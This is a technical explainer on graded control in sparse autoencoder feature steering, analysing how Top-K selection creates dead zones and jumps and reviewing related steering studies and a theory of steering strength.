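# Graded control in sparse autoencoder steering and the alternatives to Top-K selection

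## Sparse autoencoders, feature steering and graded control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. These parts are called features, or latents, and a good feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of a particular bridge or bugs in computer code. In feature steering, researchers change the strength of a feature while the model is running and observe the effect on its output.

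For many purposes, it matters whether steering strength can be adjusted gradually or only switched on and off. Someone who wants a model to be slightly more cautious needs something between no change and constant refusal. Many SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each input, a rule known as Top-K selection. This rule may make steering all-or-nothing, depending on where in the SAE the edit happens and how one defines graded control.

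### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has an activation vector, a list of numbers that has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the resulting chain as the "residual stream", a direct path from the model's input to its output. A change to the vector at one layer therefore reaches all later layers, which is why steering can work.

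The individual entries of the vector rarely mean much by themselves. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses that would explain this. The first is that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space. The second, superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both hold, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, and an SAE is an attempt to learn the list and the weights.

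It does so in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

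The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. The expression inside the outer brackets gives each feature a score, its pre-activation, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ belongs to one feature and is that feature's decoder direction, $d_i$. So the second equation also reads

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i ,$$

which is the weighted sum just described. Feature $i$ adds its direction $d_i$, scaled by its activation $z_i$, and an inactive feature adds nothing.

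Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$. The standard version adds an L1 penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of this kind on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the model's activations. The remaining error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is sizeable, and any steering method has to account for it.

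### Top-K selection

Gao and colleagues replaced ReLU and the penalty with a rule that Makhzani and Frey had introduced in 2013 for what they called k-sparse autoencoders:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\right)$$

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, leaving the decoder unchanged. For instance, with k = 2 and pre-activations of 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 0.4, the feature activations are 5.0, 3.0, 0 and 0. The third feature contributes nothing, although it is only 0.1 below the second. Its pre-activation would have to exceed 3.0 to be kept, and this threshold changes from token to token because it depends on the other features' pre-activations.

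Gao and colleagues adopted Top-K selection because it sets the number of active features directly, whereas an L1 penalty controls that number only indirectly, through the tuning of $\lambda$. Top-K also removes the need for the penalty, which also shrinks the activations of the features that stay active.

They checked the second point by freezing the set of active features and then searching for activation values that would reconstruct $x$ better. In ReLU models the improved values were larger on average than the originals, as expected if the penalty had pulled them down, but Top-K models showed no such bias. Their main argument for Top-K, though, was that it gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They mention steering only as a possible application for future study, so it was not a reason for choosing Top-K. In the same list of future work, they concede that forcing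 exactly k features on every token is "likely suboptimal".

### Three ways to edit a feature

Researchers change a feature's strength in three main ways. The simplest adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$$

This is additive steering, which Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use throughout *Look Before You Steer*. The SAE only supplies the direction $d_f$, so its encoder does not need to run.

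A multiplier instead scales whatever activation the feature already has, from $z_f$ to $m z_f$. By the decoder equation, the reconstruction then changes by $(m-1) z_f d_f$, and if the rest of the activation vector stays as it was, the result is

$$x' = x + (m - 1)\, z_f\, d_f .$$

Clamping sets the activation to a fixed value $c$ whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen, who follow the method of Templeton and colleagues, write it out in steps. They compute the remainder $e = x - \hat{x}$, overwrite $z_f$ with the chosen value, decode the edited $z$, and add $e$ back. The other features cancel out and leave

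$$x' = x + (c - z_f)\, d_f .$$

If $e$ were not added back, the edit would also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and one couldn't tell the effect of the feature from the effect of that deletion.

All three edits push along the same direction. They differ in how far they push on a given token. Suppose that a feature has activation 3 on one token and 0 on the next:

| Edit | Push where the activation is 3 | Push where the activation is 0 |
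|---|---|---|
| Add, with α = 2 | 2 × the decoder direction | 2 × the decoder direction |
| Multiply, with m = 2 | 3 × the decoder direction | none |
| Clamp, with c = 10 | 7 × the decoder direction | 10 × the decoder direction |

Additive steering does not depend on the feature's current activation, and clamping replaces that activation with a set value. Multiplication scales it, so no value of m has any effect where the feature is inactive. In a Top-K SAE, the selection rule therefore determines on which tokens a multiplier can have an effect. None of the three formulas reapplies the selection rule to the edited value. An edit can also be made earlier, to the pre-activation, in which case Top-K may set the edited value to zero or admit it in full.

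"Steering strength" can mean α, m or c, so strengths from different papers are not on the same scale. Khan and colleagues tested additive coefficients from 0.25 to 20, and Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features to values from 100 to 575. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the feature's largest activation on the SAE's training data.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of feature steering is a public demonstration from May 2024. In the SAE with 34 million features, Templeton and colleagues had found one whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired on text in several languages and on pictures, though the SAE was trained only on text, and it fired weakly on other landmarks. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation at every token, the model brought up the bridge in its replies, and in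 one reply it described itself as the bridge.

Anthropic then put a version with the feature turned up on its website for 24 hours. In typical replies described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and answered a request for a love story with one about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican and got "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. Anthropic produced this behavior by changing the model's activations, without retraining it or adding a hidden instruction to the prompt.

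The demonstration provides less evidence about graded control than its fame suggests. Visitors clicked a bridge icon to get the altered model, which is an on/off control, and Anthropic did not state the steering strength in its announcement. The research paper reports selected examples at selected strengths, and its aim was to confirm that features have the effects their labels suggest. The demonstration also provides no evidence about Top-K, because the SAE used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

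Templeton and colleagues typically tried clamping a feature to values between −10 and 10 times its maximum on the training data. Interesting results usually required values outside the range seen in that data. They suspect that this is because they changed one feature at a time, when normally several related features would be active together. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model tended to break down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

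### Two meanings of "top-k"

Papers on steering use "top-k" for two things. One is the SAE's activation rule, which runs inside the encoder on every token. The other is a method for choosing which features to steer with, in which a researcher scores all the features for relevance to some behaviour and keeps the k best. The researcher makes this selection before steering starts and can do so with any kind of SAE.

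Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, keep the top K = 50 pairs of features and labels, but their SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection that uses a threshold for each feature instead of a Top-K rule. Khan and colleagues' study involves both meanings of "top-k". They shortlist the 300 features whose activation frequency best separates safety-related prompts from neutral text, and the SAEs for two of their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, use BatchTopK, a variant of Top-K. Even in these two models, they steer by adding decoder directions, so no edit passes through the selection step. A finding that "top-k steering" is abrupt could therefore concern the encoder or only the number of features steered at once.

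### What graded control means

Let $B(s)$ be a measured score for the target behaviour at steering strength $s$, such as the share of prompts that the model refuses. Plotting $B$ against $s$ gives a strength-response curve. Whether control is graded depends on five properties of the curve's shape.

The curve should have no dead zone, meaning no range of strengths over which the edit changes nothing. A dead zone is easy to confuse with a slow start. Khan and colleagues define the cost of steering a feature as the smallest coefficient that lifts the behaviour by a set amount $T$:

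$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge T\}$$

They measured refusals and set the threshold $T$ at 10 percentage points. For one SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached the threshold at coefficients between 2 and 10, and none reached it at 1 or below. Those features may still have had smaller effects at low coefficients. The keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals, so the coefficients needed to reach the threshold are probably lower than measured. Because the steering was additive, a selection rule acting on the edit can't be the reason the features reached the threshold only at higher coefficients.

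The behaviour should also increase monotonically with steering strength, but it often doesn't. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, over coefficients from 1 to 20, the expression of personality traits rises at first, peaks at low to moderate strength and then falls, while the coherence of the text drops throughout. These results come from steering vectors built from example data, without an SAE.

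A steering curve with no dead zone or reversal can still be too steep for graded control, going from no effect to full effect within a small part of the range. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a scaling factor that saturates almost immediately and so works as an on/off switch. Varying the number of steered layers in the same model gave a smooth increase. The paper measured the shift in the model's internal representations, which is only a proxy for behaviour, but the result shows that abruptness can come from the choice of which parameter to vary.

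The usable range, meaning the strengths at which the behaviour changes while the output stays coherent, should be wide. Because units differ between methods, the fairest measure of width is probably the ratio of the highest usable strength to the lowest. Both limits depend on the thresholds chosen for behaviour change and coherence. Khan and colleagues discard an output if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or is very improbable under the unsteered model. At one layer, this removed about 24% of their data. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the choice of strength "largely heuristic" and likewise recommends searching only below the point of clear degeneration.

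Finally, control should work in both directions. ReLU never yields a negative activation, but a researcher can still clamp a feature to a negative value, which subtracts its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for errors in code both ways. At three times the feature's maximum activation, the model produced an error message for code that had no bug. At minus five times the maximum, it was given buggy code and predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. One direction can be easier than the other. In a deep layer of Gemma-2-9B, Khan and colleagues found that 46 of 100 features never raised refusals by 10 points at any coefficient up to 20, but when they inspected outputs at −20, refusals had dropped substantially.

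## How Top-K selection produces dead zones and jumps

Top-K selection can directly interfere with an edit only if the edit passes through it. A researcher can edit the pre-activations before selection, the feature activations that remain after selection, or the activation vector itself, without running the SAE on the edited vector.

Suppose an SAE has six features and k = 3, and the pre-activations on some token are 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Top-K keeps the values of features 1, 2 and 3 and sets the other three feature activations to 0. A researcher wants to strengthen feature 4. After each edit to the SAE's values, they decode the result and add back the reconstruction error from the unedited token, so that only the edit changes the activation vector.

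### Editing before selection

The researcher adds δ to feature 4's pre-activation and then applies Top-K. To be among the three largest, feature 4's pre-activation must exceed 3.0, the third-largest value among the other features.

| δ | Edited score of feature 4 | Activation of feature 3 | Activation of feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
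| 1.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

(At δ = 1.8 the two scores tie, and the example gives the place to the feature with the lower number.) In terms of the activation vector, the edit is

$$x'(\delta) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } \delta \le 1.8 \\ x + (1.2 + \delta)\, d_4 - 3.0\, d_3 & \text{if } \delta > 1.8 \end{cases}$$

The edit has no effect until δ passes 1.8. Feature 4 then jumps from 0 to just over 3.0 and displaces feature 3 in the same step. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after that step therefore shows the combined effect of strengthening feature 4 and deleting feature 3.

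The same holds for any inactive feature $f$ with pre-activation $a_f$. Let $\tau$ be the selection boundary, the k-th largest pre-activation among $f$'s competitors. The dead zone has width $\tau - a_f$, and the feature's activation then jumps from zero to $\tau$. Features 5 and 6 have longer dead zones than feature 4 (2.2 and 2.9), but they would jump to the same activation, 3.0. Adding to the pre-activation cannot give any of these features an activation of 1 or 2 on this token. Multiplying the pre-activation has the same problem. Feature 4 stays at zero until the multiplier passes 2.5, and a larger multiplier only makes a negative pre-activation more negative.

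Top-K removes the range of weak activations between zero and the boundary, but "all-or-nothing" is too strong a description because control outside that range is still graded. Past the boundary, feature 4's activation rises in step with δ. Feature 1 is already active, so it has no dead zone when the researcher raises it. Lowering an active feature also works smoothly at first. If the researcher reduces feature 3's score, its activation falls from 3.0 towards 1.2, where feature 4 takes its place and feature 3 drops to zero.

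The jump has been studied in another setting. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, built image classifiers whose layers keep only their k largest values, which is the same rule as Top-K. They wanted the discontinuity. An attacker who looks for a small change to an image that will fool a classifier usually follows the gradient, and the gradient is undefined where the output jumps. Their explanation carries over to the SAE decoder: when one unit replaces another in the selected set, the weight column of the first vanishes and the column of the second appears at once. At the moment of the swap both units have the same value $\tau$, so the decoder's output changes by

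$$\tau\,(d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}}).$$

The size of the jump therefore depends on how different the two decoder directions are. If $d_3$ and $d_4$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the jump in the example has length 4.2. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, it has length 1.3, because the incoming feature mostly replaces what the outgoing one contributed. ReLU also changes slope at its cut-off, but its output is continuous there because a feature enters with an activation of zero.

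Xiao and colleagues note that keeping a smaller share of the units makes the jumps larger, because the lowest value kept is then higher. In the example, feature 6 would have to exceed 3.0 to be kept with k = 3, but only 1.2 with k = 4 and 0.8 with k = 5.

The jump can disappear when k is large enough. Many implementations apply ReLU as well as Top-K, so a feature with a negative score stays at zero even when it is among the k largest. Gao and colleagues do this in their code but found that it made no visible difference to training, since the k largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, however, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 with k up to 128 and found that the k-th largest score is frequently negative as k grows. In that case the effective boundary is zero, so a feature enters with an activation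 of zero and displaces no active feature. Whether a given Top-K SAE has large jumps is therefore partly an empirical question, which one could settle by recording the k-th largest score on ordinary text.

The dead zone and jump described above are for a single token. The Top-K boundary varies across tokens, but a researcher normally applies the same δ to all of them. If the feature's distance from the boundary were spread evenly between 0 and 4 across tokens, δ = 1 would bring the feature into the Top-K on a quarter of them and δ = 2 on half. Average activation would then rise smoothly with δ even though each token had its own dead zone and jump, so a smooth strength-response curve doesn't rule out abrupt changes on individual tokens.

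A researcher might also make the edit even earlier, by adding $\alpha\, d_4$ to the activation vector, running the SAE on the edited vector and passing its reconstruction on to the next layer. This changes each feature $i$'s pre-activation by $\alpha\, (w_i \cdot d_4)$, where $w_i$ is feature $i$'s row of the encoder matrix. Feature 4 still has to cross the boundary, but features that are already active may change at any strength, and the boundary itself moves. But if the researcher recomputes the reconstruction error on the edited vector and adds it back, the sum is exactly $x + \alpha\, d_4$, so selection has no effect for any value of k.

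### Multiplying and clamping after selection

Top-K sets feature 4's activation to exactly zero, so on this token a multiplier's dead zone covers every strength. For some features this may be true of every token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives how this can happen. If the model's activation vectors have a large average component, that component shifts each feature's pre-activation by a fixed amount, and the differences between inputs may be too small to change the ranking. Top-K then picks essentially the same k features on every input. In the limiting case, with k = 64 and 8,192 features, all but those 64 are dead, or 99.2%. That figure is calculated for an extreme case, and Gao and colleagues' training methods left only 7% of features dead in their largest SAE. A multiplier can never affect a dead feature, but the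 feature's decoder direction is still available for other edits.

Clamping avoids dead zones and jumps because it adds $(c - z_f)\, d_f$ even where $z_f$ is zero, and this push changes in proportion as the researcher varies $c$. It also displaces no other feature from the Top-K selection. With $z_4 = 0$, clamping feature 4 to 0.5 adds exactly half a unit of its decoder direction, which an edit before selection could not do.

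Switching on a clamp can itself cause an abrupt change, because no single value of $c$ leaves every token unedited. Setting $c$ to zero, for example, changes nothing where the feature is inactive but removes five units where its activation is 5.

Top-K affects clamping through $z_f$. The rule gives $z_f = 0$ for a score of 1.2 and for a score of −4 alike, so the clamp pushes equally hard in both cases and ignores how nearly active the feature was. The effect is most visible close to the boundary. Keep the other five scores as they were and let the researcher clamp feature 4 to 2.0:

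- On a token where its score is 2.9, the feature is inactive, and the clamp adds 2.0 units of its direction.
- On a token where its score is 3.1, the feature is active, and the clamp removes 1.1 units.

If the scores measured how much of the concept each token contained, the first token would end with 4.9 units and the second with 2.0. The clamp would give both tokens the same feature activation in the SAE code, but it would push two almost identical tokens apart, because the unselected part of the concept stays in the reconstruction error, which the researcher adds back.

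However, a pre-activation is an imperfect measure of a concept's presence, because an active feature also raises the pre-activations of features that point in similar directions. In the example, feature 1 has an activation of 5.0. If the encoder row for feature 4 has a dot product of 0.24 with $d_1$, feature 1 alone gives feature 4 a pre-activation of 1.2. The concept behind feature 4 could then be absent from the text, in which case feature 4's correct activation would be zero.

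Some Top-K variants also treat negative scores differently. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of steering in vision models, describes a version that keeps the k scores with the largest absolute value. In that version, a score of −4 could survive selection, and the change a clamp makes would then depend on it.

### Why small activations are set to zero

Because weak scores are often interference, Gao and colleagues count their removal as a benefit. Among the advantages of Top-K they list "effectively clamping small activations to zero", which they say makes features more monosemantic, meaning that a feature responds to one thing instead of several. ("Clamping" here refers to what the selection rule does on every token and has nothing to do with a steering edit.)

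Gao and colleagues' evidence comes from an automated method called Neuron to Graph. It takes passages that activate a feature, finds the shortest stretch of text that still does so, and tests which words in it can be replaced. From this it builds text patterns meant to predict when the feature is active. Recall, the share of a feature's activations that the patterns predicted, was more than 1.5 times as high for Top-K SAEs as for ReLU SAEs with the same number of features and a similar number active. Precision, the share of predicted activations that really occurred, was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. They conclude that Top-K features have fewer spurious activations.

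That is good evidence that Top-K makes it easier to say when a feature is on, but much weaker evidence about how strongly the feature should be on, because the measure treats every activation as either present or absent, a limitation Gao and colleagues point out. A rule that removes weak interference will also remove weak but real signals, and the pattern test does not measure how many of each it removed. Losing a few faint signals may be acceptable to someone who wants to read the model. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to edit before selection, because a gentle setting would have to produce the weak activations that Top-K discards.

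### Adding the decoder direction

Additive steering avoids the selection rule because the vector it adds, $\alpha\, d_f$, depends on neither $a_f$ nor $\tau$. Top-K therefore does not directly limit the strength of an additive edit.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes this route to avoid the reconstruction error that could result from decoding an edited code and substituting the result. Its experiments run an SAE over a batch of example texts, look for features that are active across the batch, and use each feature's decoder direction as an ordinary steering vector. An activation rule still determines which features count as active in the examples, but it isn't applied during steering.

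Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, added the output of a Top-K SAE to the text embeddings of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They encode a short prompt $x_C$ that describes the concept and compute

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\left(\lambda\, z(x_C)\right),$$

where $z(x_C)$ is the Top-K code of the concept prompt and λ is the steering strength. Since λ multiplies the code after selection, changing it can't admit or remove a feature. With k = 32 and the concept of nudity, they measured the share of generated images in which a detector still found nudity:

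| λ | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 17.8% |
| −0.1 | 2.59% |
| −0.2 | 1.23% |
| −0.3 | 0.87% |
| −0.4 | 0.60% |
| −0.5 | 0.36% |

The share falls at every step, so a Top-K SAE does not by itself make steering all-or-nothing. But the control isn't especially fine, because about 87% of the total reduction comes between 0 and −0.1, where Kim and Ghadiyaram report no intermediate values. They also count each image as either containing nudity or not, so we can't tell from the table whether individual images change gradually. The selection rule did not act on λ, so the steepness must have another cause.

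Top-K can still influence additive steering through training. Features compete for k places while the SAE learns its decoder directions, so those directions may differ from ones learned under another rule. Selection also affects methods that build a steering vector from many feature activations. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use one such method for robot control in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, as a baseline for a different method. They train a Top-K SAE with k = 64 for each task, average the feature activations for successful and failed attempts separately, and drop features that are rarely active or that behave alike in both groups. The steering vector is the decoded difference between the averages, scaled to unit length. A feature that often scored just below the Top-K boundary on successful attempts would contribute little to those averages, however informative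 its scores were.

Miao and colleagues tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, kept the best for each task, and chose not to implement clamping. Their results show how well the vector works at its best setting, but not how the robot's behaviour changes between settings. All their SAEs used the same selection rule.

The table below compares the edits for feature 4 in the worked example. A "jump" is a discontinuous change in the activation vector on a single token as the researcher raises the strength. Later layers may still turn a continuous edit into a sudden change in output.

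| Edit | Dead zone | Jump | Displacement of other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add δ to the pre-activation, then select | Up to δ = 1.8 | Yes, feature 4 enters at just over 3.0 | Feature 3 drops from 3.0 to 0 |
| Multiply the pre-activation by m, then select | Up to m = 2.5 | Yes, feature 4 enters at just over 3.0 | Feature 3 drops from 3.0 to 0 |
| Multiply the activation after selection | Every value of m | No | None |
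| Clamp the activation to c after selection | None | No | None |
| Add α times the decoder direction to x | None | No | None |

### Features near the boundary

In the example, feature 4's score was well away from the boundary. In a trained SAE with thousands of features, many scores can lie close to the boundary, and small changes to the input are then enough to change which features are selected.

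Huang and colleagues measured this with paraphrases. They took features that were active on a source text, had the SAE encode a paraphrase of it, and checked whether each feature was still active. Rare features, which they define as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, often were not. In a set of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, the share of rare features that stayed active fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Dictionary size made little difference. Features active on at least half of all inputs were much more stable.

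A feature's distance from the Top-K cut-off predicted whether it would drop out under paraphrase. Huang and colleagues grouped active features by how far their scores lay above the cut-off. Paraphrasing deactivated 94.1% of features in the nearest group, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. One rare feature ranked 128th, the last place selected, with a score only 0.022 above the cut-off. After a rewording that preserved the meaning, it fell to rank 155 and became inactive.

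A larger k lowers the boundary, which makes each jump smaller, but it also puts more scores close to the boundary. The share of inputs on which the k-th and (k+1)-th scores differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% at k = 32 to 54% at k = 128. Xiao and colleagues had already derived how wide a layer with random weights must be before an input change of a given size almost certainly alters the selected set. Their result assumes that the share of units kept stays constant as the layer grows. SAE designers instead fix k, which turns the condition into a requirement on k that depends only logarithmically on width. That fits the GPT-2 measurements, although a trained SAE doesn't have random weights.

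These experiments did not involve steering, but they imply that using a multiplier to double a rare feature's activation would affect the original sentence and not a paraphrase in which the feature has dropped out. Two requests with the same meaning could therefore be treated differently at the same setting. How often this would happen in practice is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors over each text before encoding it, while steering usually acts token by token.

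They also tried to fix the problem during training. Forcing a wider gap at the boundary halved the share of crowded inputs but roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error and left more features dead. A more targeted penalty keeps features that are active on the source text ranked above the closest competing features on the paraphrase. It raised the stability of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% on held-out test texts and barely changed the reconstruction error. The boundary remained as crowded as before, so the penalty changed which features were selected but did not remove the jump. On Gemma-2-9B, the same penalty had almost no effect.

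Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested selection with random noise instead of paraphrases. In a variational SAE, the encoder produces an average and a spread for each feature, then draws a random value from that distribution. Baker and Li used Top-K on these values to select 256 of 2,048 features in a one-layer language model. They then ran the same token through the encoder twice and compared the two selected sets.

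The sets shared few features. Their Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, ranged from 0.075 at the highest noise level to 0.29 at the lowest, compared with 0.067 for two random sets. At an intermediate noise level the index was 0.109, which corresponds to roughly 50 shared features out of 256, where chance would give 32.

One reason is that the scores were very close together. In an ordinary Top-K SAE trained without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th scores was 0.0001, and even the smallest noise level tested was at least 80 times as large as the measured gaps. Steering the 257th feature before selection would produce almost no dead zone, while steering a feature far down the ranking would produce a long one. How steerable a feature appears would then depend on its rank on the given token.

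But the noise was too large to isolate the boundary. In one trained model, 71% of the selected features had not been among the top 256 before the noise was added, and about a quarter had started from an average value of zero. So the noise scrambled the whole ranking, including places near the top. An ordinary Top-K SAE has no such noise and always selects the same set for the same vector. The experiment shows that selection is fragile when many scores are disturbed at once, which editing the activation vector before encoding might do. It doesn't show how selection would respond to a steering edit of normal size. Baker and Li also acknowledge that they tested only one small model at one layer.

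### Who claims that Top-K limits steering

The formulas show that an edit made before Top-K selection can produce a dead zone and a jump. It is harder to find a source for the broader claim that SAEs with Top-K give a narrower range of useful steering strengths.

The closest statement is in *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes keeping the k activations with the largest absolute value, whether positive or negative. *AbsTopK* describes ordinary Top-K as a hard constraint that discards all but the most prominent positive activations, and calls keeping both signs critical for "nuanced and bidirectional control". The new rule scored higher than Top-K on a set of steering and probing benchmarks, and the paper attributes the improvement to the retained negative activations.

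This is a hypothesis about why one rule scored better, not a finding about graded control. AbsTopK still keeps exactly k features, so an edit made before selection would still cross a selection boundary and meet a dead zone and a jump. Any advantage over Top-K must therefore come from something else. The benchmark results also don't measure the response to gradually increasing strength. The paper emphasises spurious correlation removal (SCR), which deletes features linked to an irrelevant attribute and measures how far a classifier stops relying on that attribute. Deleting a feature is an edit at a single strength. Baker and Li also cite an audit by Chanin (2026) that casts doubt on the benchmark itself, because SCR ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

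Other studies compare steering across SAEs without isolating the selection rule or the range of steering strengths. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives each of 90 SAEs one score for interpretability and one for steering gain, and finds almost no correlation between them. A single steering score per SAE can't show where the response begins or how steeply it rises.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares three ways of setting the strength of an edit: a fixed coefficient, a coefficient scaled to the typical size of the activation vector, and a target change in the feature's pre-activation. Scaling to the size of the vector got the best average rating from a language model judge, while a fixed coefficient more often produced large changes. The main experiments then used a fixed coefficient of 5. They compared SAEs trained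 with and without a penalty on large weights, but both groups used Top-K, so the comparison doesn't test Top-K against an alternative.

No published study appears to have trained SAEs that differ only in their selection rule, applied the same edit to matching features, and compared the full strength-response curves. The claim that Top-K narrows the usable range is therefore still a conjecture. In additive steering and clamping, there is also no direct mechanism by which the selection rule would narrow it.

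## How the rest of the model responds to steering strength

Additive steering and clamping change the activation vector smoothly, whether or not the SAE uses Top-K. The model's behaviour can still change abruptly, because several steps lie between the activation vector and a score such as the share of prompts the model refuses. The later layers process the edited vector and produce a logit, a raw score, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Finally, a classifier usually labels the whole reply as showing the behaviour or not.

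Suppose a reply must start with either a refusal or an answer, and that the refusal's logit is initially 4 below the answer's. If each unit of steering strength α closes the gap by 1, the probability of a refusal is

$$p(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4-\alpha}}$$

This probability is 2% with no steering, 12% at strength 2, 50% at 4, 88% at 6 and 98% at 8. The logits change at a constant rate, but most of the change in probability happens between strengths 2 and 6. If the model always picks the most probable token, the curve becomes a step, with the model answering at every strength below 4 and refusing at every strength above it. Because the model continues from what it has already written, one token can decide the label of the whole reply.

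### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau extend this reasoning to a whole vocabulary in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Their steering vector $v$ is a difference of means, the average activation over contexts that express a concept minus the average over contexts that don't. They study the effect of adding $\alpha v$ in a simplified language model, where each context has its own activation vector and a single matrix $W$ converts that vector directly into logits.

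They also assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that a context contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. Their last assumption is that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. They concede that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

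For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the concept's contexts minus its average log-probability after the other contexts. Because the model has learned its data exactly, adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a shift that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax. The steered probability is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

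and its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha),$$

where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$, so the average keeps rising and eventually overtakes every token except those with the very highest $M$. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and fall as the strength increases. Tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens in it.

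For example, suppose a concept has two tokens. Token A starts at 2% and has $M = 2$, token B starts at 0.1% and has $M = 3$, and all other tokens have $M = 0$.

| Strength | Token A | Token B | Concept (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 1.8% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 16.3% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 47.0% | 47.2% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 72.9% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 100.0% |

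Token A rises and then falls, while the concept as a whole only rises, along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and his co-authors prove that this holds for any target concept in their model. Most other concepts eventually lose all their probability. (The paper's text describes some of them as returning to their unsteered value, but the limit it derives is a probability of zero.)

In the example, the concept score rises by nearly 80 percentage points between strengths 1 and 3. Above strength 3, the score can barely increase further, but the output keeps changing because token B is displacing token A. A classifier that checks only for the concept would miss this change, because the reply would stay on topic while becoming more repetitive.

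The theory also covers damage to the model's general ability. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and for small α it increases by approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that follow it. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model, by assumption, already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. The concept's probability does have such a term. Halving a small steering strength therefore removes about three quarters of the damage but only about half of the intended effect, which is a reason to expect some usable range at low strengths.

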